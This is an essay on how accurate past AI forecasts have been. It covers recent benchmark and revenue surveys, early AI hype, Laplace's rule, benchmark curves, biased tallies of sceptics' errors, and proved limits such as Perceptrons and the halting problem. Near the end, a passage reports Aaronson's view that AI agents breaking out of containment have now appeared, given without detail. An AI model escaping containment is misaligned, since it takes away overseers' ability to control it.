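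Forecasters also have evidence of AI progress from their own work. In August 2025 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thought they were close. He cites an announcement that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the ForecastBench test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin that could easily have been chance.

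### Forecasts that were close or too fast

Not everyone underestimated AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the end of 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). They were mostly followers of that website, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

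| Question about the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
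| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The participants had some help because, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. Forecasting 40 per cent was still bold. The people who expected machines to overtake humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year did not show which group was right about the following decade.

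*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecast faster progress. It describes AI systems taking over programming and AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed the scenario, which they had co-written, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they estimated that the measurable trends were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. At that pace, developments that take 12 months in the scenario would take about 16.

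OpenAI's value shows how the measure works. In the scenario, leading companies are worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so progress was about a third as fast as predicted. The scenario also predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score by then was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the prediction.

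Such a grade depends on how one combines the results. In February, averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent instead of 65, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the method that gave the lower figure. They also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress on programming tasks was at 66 per cent of the pace shown in that graph, but 104 per cent of the pace their model actually implied.

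An older Metaculus tournament used 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not biased towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters underestimated test scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

Prieto doubts that all these questions measured progress in AI. Some were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given six months may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts were also not very good, averaging 0.7 on a scale where a forecast of complete uncertainty scores zero, compared with 2.2 for similar questions across the site.

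### Promises that failed

The most famous overestimates come from the founders of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People usually quote this prediction from his 1965 book.

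Muehlhauser read many of these predictions in their original context and concluded that early AI hype was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon, for example, expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. This makes his prediction about employment more moderate, but he still said that machines would be able to do all the work, and by 1980 they couldn't.

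Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. An often-repeated quotation from a *Life* magazine article has him saying in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and described the robot it covered as having abilities it lacked.

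In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would reach the level of a genius and begin improving themselves in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he had moved his date to about 1994, 24 years away, when he expected a machine that surpassed every human intellect.

Other researchers at the time were more cautious than the famous optimists. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27 per cent said computers would have the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32 per cent said it would take between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50.

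For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. A date about 20 years away is convenient because it is close enough to matter but too distant to check soon. But collections like this depend on whose predictions survive. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in one such collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

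More recent predictions have had shorter deadlines. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The same year, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he said there would be a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. None of these predictions came true by its deadline.

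AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 such predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as wrong, including Hinton's and Amodei's. The website deliberately covers the loudest predictions, so its count is weak evidence of how well people forecast AI in general. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

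Todd thinks the heads of AI companies have been only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. He suggests that if they say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. That is useful for short deadlines, but the same factor of three would stretch a three-year prediction to up to nine years.

### Which forecasts went wrong

Forecasts of AI were much too optimistic in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Muehlhauser, the next wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, was mainly about commercial programs for specialised jobs. The forecasts AI Impacts collected from researchers in 2016 were roughly right for the next six years. Most of the panels and surveys since 2022 have underestimated what AI would be able to do. The comparison is rough because the early forecasts are mostly remarks by individuals, while the later ones come mostly from surveys. The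 recent underestimates are also far from independent, since the same few models beat the forecasts on one test after another.

People have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and overestimate how quickly it would change the world outside them. Hinton's prediction involved both test performance and wider change. Researchers can test how well AI reads scans, but replacing radiologists also depends on hospitals, regulators and the rest of radiologists' work. For Musk's robotaxi prediction and Amodei's 90 per cent prediction to come true, many people likewise had to adopt a technology. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

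Revenue is an exception. The AI companies earned almost twice as much in 2025 as AI Digest's followers had forecast, even though those followers were unusually optimistic about AI. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue in 2026, though by less. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of December, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI is also spreading through workplaces slightly faster than forecasters expected. Most LEAP forecasts put its share of work at about 4 per cent by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent.

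Simple rules have often done as well as people. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a program that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than continuing the trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which makes simple rules hard to beat. Metaculus found that forecasts on 152 of its AI questions clearly beat naive guesses.

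In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored his own predictions about AI. He did best on familiar subjects and where he could extend a series of figures, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts. His overall Brier score was 0.22.

Forecasters who extend a trend still have to choose which one. The LEAP experts' forecast of 3.4 hours on METR's measure amounted to a doubling about every seven months. A doubling every four months would have given more than six hours, close to Todd's prediction of six. He writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued.

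He also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, adding 2 points a year gives 10 per cent three years later, while doubling every year gives 32. But doubling has to stop before 100 per cent, and people who expect it to continue can forecast too high as scores near the top, as forecasters did on SWE-bench Verified. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in 2025, which seemed generous, but it grew almost fivefold.

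Forecasters had no trend to extrapolate for the result that surprised them most. FrontierMath scores rose month by month, but AI had solved no Millennium problems until 2026.

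## What past errors of prediction do and do not prove

Until 2026, anyone could truthfully say that AI had never solved a Millennium problem. People often argue from such facts that AI will not do what it has never done. Their opponents reply that sceptics have been wrong before, so they are wrong now. Both arguments reason from past cases to the next one and depend on which past cases one counts and how.

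### "AI has never done X, so it will not"

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for how much a run of failures should count. Suppose that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N years without success, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + 2)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied this rule to programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. It counted 64 years of failure from 1956, when AI research began, which gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance in the next 16 years. So even a simple count of failures doesn't support the claim that such programs will not be built.

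Davidson thought 20 per cent was too high, because the rule assumes that the researchers of 1956 had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in their first year. When he lowered that to 1 in 300, the chance of success by 2036 fell to 4 per cent. With comparable assumptions, the chance was 8 per cent if he counted researchers' years of work instead of calendar years, and 15 per cent if he counted computing power. He expected both to grow quickly, which would mean more attempts in the same period. All these calculations used the same record of failure, and only the definition of an attempt changed.

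None of them takes account of how close the failures came to success. Laplace knew that his rule left out this kind of knowledge. He applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and remarked that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule implies. With AI, test scores can supply some of this knowledge.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate a model's score to its capability C and the difficulty D of the test:

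score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

The constant α controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Imagine a benchmark of 100 problems with α equal to 1. In the first year C − D is −9, and it rises by 1.5 every year. A critic says AI will never solve half of the problems.

| Year | C − D | Problems solved | Laplace's chance of reaching 50 next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 33% |
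| 2 | −7.5 | 0 | 25% |
| 3 | −6 | 0 | 20% |
| 4 | −4.5 | 1 | 17% |
| 5 | −3 | 5 | 14% |
| 6 | −1.5 | 18 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 0 | 50 | – |

Capability rises by the same amount every year, but the score hardly moves for four years and then goes from 5 to 50 in two. Laplace's rule gives its lowest chance just before the critic is proved wrong. After year 6, extending the trend in C − D would correctly predict a score of 50, while adding the previous year's gain of 13 problems would predict 31.

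In year 3 the benchmark shows no trend, so forecasters also need easier tests. Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks for this reason. They point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. On their combined scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

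Even a clear trend in capability doesn't show how far away success is. Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates are very uncertain for the hardest benchmarks, because nearly all scores on them are close to the bottom. If C − D in the example had started at −18, the first three scores would still have been zero, but AI would have solved half the problems in year 13 instead of year 7.

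How fast AI seems to improve also depends on the choice of scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that a gain of 0.55 units, a year's progress, multiplies the length of the tasks a model can complete by about 7.6. The same progress looks steady when graphed in units and explosive when graphed by task length. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* uses this contrast to argue that nobody yet knows how to measure AI capability properly.

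Many famous firsts are pass-or-fail events, which make steady progress look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when a test reports only whether a score has passed some threshold, its result can change sharply while the score changes smoothly. For example, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best programs' ratings rose fairly regularly from 1984 to 2018, and that the most notable jump was worth about four years of ordinary progress. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) puts the usual gain at about 50 points a year. At that rate, a program 400 points behind the world champion, which would score about 9 per cent against him, draws level in eight years. Yet despite this steady progress, no program beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

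Trends can also end. Princeton CITP cites an estimate that perfect chess would have a rating of about 3600. The best programs were already at 3400 to 3500, so the rise in ratings could last only a few more years. Some jumps may also be real, so a series of zero scores is compatible with steady progress but isn't evidence of it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, including translation from French to English, on which performance rose sharply even when the scoring gave partial credit.

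### "Sceptics have been wrong before"

Suppose people make 100 claims that AI will not do something within ten years, and 30 turn out to be wrong. A writer who collects only those 30 will have a list on which sceptics were wrong every time, although 70 of the 100 claims were right. Collecting only the failed predictions of optimists can make them look just as unreliable.

Even a complete collection of published predictions might not represent what researchers expected. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI publications gave no opinion about the pace of progress, and that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Simon and Minsky may therefore have been more optimistic than most of their colleagues.

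A fair sample would include every claim from a source chosen before anyone knew the results. Each claim would need fixed wording, a deadline and a rule for partial success, and someone other than the forecaster should judge it. The State of AI Report (2026) meets most of these conditions. It publishes checkable predictions every year, never edits them, and grades them all a year later. It counted two of its ten forecasts from 2025 as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses, a success rate of 20 per cent, or 70 per cent if partial hits count. The report acknowledges that readers should be suspicious of the partial hits because it grades its own predictions.

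Sceptics can look much better when judged by complete lists of their predictions than by collections of famous mistakes. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks settled seven of his predictions early. In six of them, he had predicted that something would not happen before a certain year. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. He judged all six correct. He had also predicted that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, which he admitted was too optimistic.

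davegoldblatt, in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, reports on 2,218 testable claims that Marcus made between 2022 and 2026. Such a large number is reassuring only if the claims are different from one another. If a writer says in forty posts that models will keep making things up, counting by post turns one correct idea into forty successes.

A count also gives trivial and important predictions the same weight. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus judged his seven main predictions for 2024 almost entirely right, with a "possible asterisk" for OpenAI's o3. But o3 was an early example of the reasoning models that produced much of the later progress, so this possible miss mattered more than several of the successes.

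Even a fair failure rate is only a starting point for judging a new claim. Suppose 50 of the 100 claims were about tests on a computer and 25 of those failed, while the other 50 were about physical work and five failed. The overall failure rate is still 30 per cent, but a new claim about mathematics belongs with the first group, which failed half the time, and a claim about household robots belongs with the second, which failed a tenth of the time.

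### Changing the standard

Some critics respond to a failed prediction by saying that the task never required intelligence. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". People now call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made a similar remark around 1970, usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler writes in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and therefore deny that anything a machine or an animal can do is intelligent.

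Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, argues that this denial always comes after the machine has succeeded. That is too strong, since Chollet never claimed that solving his ARC puzzles would amount to general intelligence. Krašovec suggests that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they find it hard to credit a machine with intelligence without self-awareness. This might explain why people argue about whether AlphaGo was intelligent, but it doesn't affect whether AlphaGo could beat Lee Sedol, so predictions about results are more useful than predictions about intelligence.

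Aaronson made his complaint about a "shell game" in September 2026, a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He asked people who keep finding reasons why the latest result doesn't count to imagine hearing the news twenty years earlier. Would they have agreed then that it looked like the start of an AI singularity, a period in which AI transforms the world by improving itself? Aaronson would have. He and his colleagues would have seen a solved Millennium problem and AI agents breaking out of containment as warning signs, and he thinks both have now appeared.

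Looking back at old predictions is a good way to catch people who have forgotten what they used to believe, but those beliefs may have been wrong. We can use exams to judge abilities they don't directly test because, in people, those abilities tend to go with the ones tested. Deep Blue showed that a machine can have one such ability without the others. It would have been silly to call it generally intelligent just because Hofstadter had thought that only a generally intelligent machine could be a chess champion.

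An honest critic who revises a test admits that the original prediction failed. The critic then names an ability that the old test was supposed to indicate and that the system that passed still lacks, and proposes a new test for it before anyone knows the result. People who have the ability should be able to pass the new test. A critic who says only that the old test never mattered is evading the result.

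Brooks is a borderline case. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for achievements that resemble what he said would take longer but differ from what people had promised. He puts Waymo's taxis there because remote staff can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light, and other workers come to close doors that passengers leave open. Anyone can check these facts, but he introduced the category seven years after making his predictions. In his favour, he now counts Waymo's service when judging his prediction that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large American cities before 2028, which makes that prediction more likely to fail.

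Revisions to a claim can each be reasonable and still add up to an evasion. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes critics who list easy problems that a language model gets wrong, see a larger model solve them, and then find slightly harder problems that supposedly require true intelligence. The failures are real each time. But if the critics' theory is that larger models cannot fix such failures, its prediction was wrong every time one did, and listing new failures doesn't change that.

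### Limits that people have proved

A proved limit deserves more weight than a conjectured one, provided that the proof covers the system in question. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks with one layer of adjustable weights cannot do certain tasks. The smallest example is to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. The network outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, so its weights would have to meet four conditions:

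- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so θ ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No suitable weights exist, so more training cannot help.

A second layer removes the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a final unit outputs 1 if the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that networks could have more layers, but they judged intuitively that this extension was "sterile". This conjecture was wrong. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing" as a result of the book. People who try to use the data-processing inequality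 to rule out self-training make a similar mistake, because they apply a true theorem about information to a question about computation.

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. If a program H could do this, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever, so H is wrong either way.

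No new training method can get around this proof, but people may face the same limit. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A few lines of code can search for an exception and stop if they find one. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops could have settled the conjecture when it appeared.

Critics have used a related theorem, by Kurt Gödel, to argue that machines cannot be intelligent. Gödel showed that if a formal system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has rules that a computer could apply, there are true statements it cannot prove. Muehlhauser found the critics' argument in a 1961 book by the librarian Mortimer Taube, who never seemed to answer the obvious objection that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so machines might be too. The philosophers who believe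 that human minds escape such limits would have to show that people can reliably do something that no program can.

### Which predictions of a limit deserve attention

A useful prediction of a limit has a date and a test, as David Levy's chess bet did. It also includes an explanation of what will stop AI from succeeding and a reason to expect that obstacle to remain if engineers change their methods. Bar-Hillel's claim about translation included a clear explanation, but the obstacle disappeared once models could learn about the world from text.

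Brooks has a better argument for his prediction that no robot will help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He argues that nobody has yet reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. Whatever method engineers use, they will need time to get from a demonstration to a product that is safe around frail people. This reasoning is convincing because the deadline is only two years away, and it would not support the same prediction for the next thirty years.

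People who predict that AI will have no limits should meet the same standard. In his 2017 essay, Brooks objected to arguments that credit future AI with unlimited, almost magical powers, because no evidence could refute such arguments. Some limits apply whatever the method. For example, no algorithm can work out a fact from data that have no bearing on it, though a new measurement could supply that fact.
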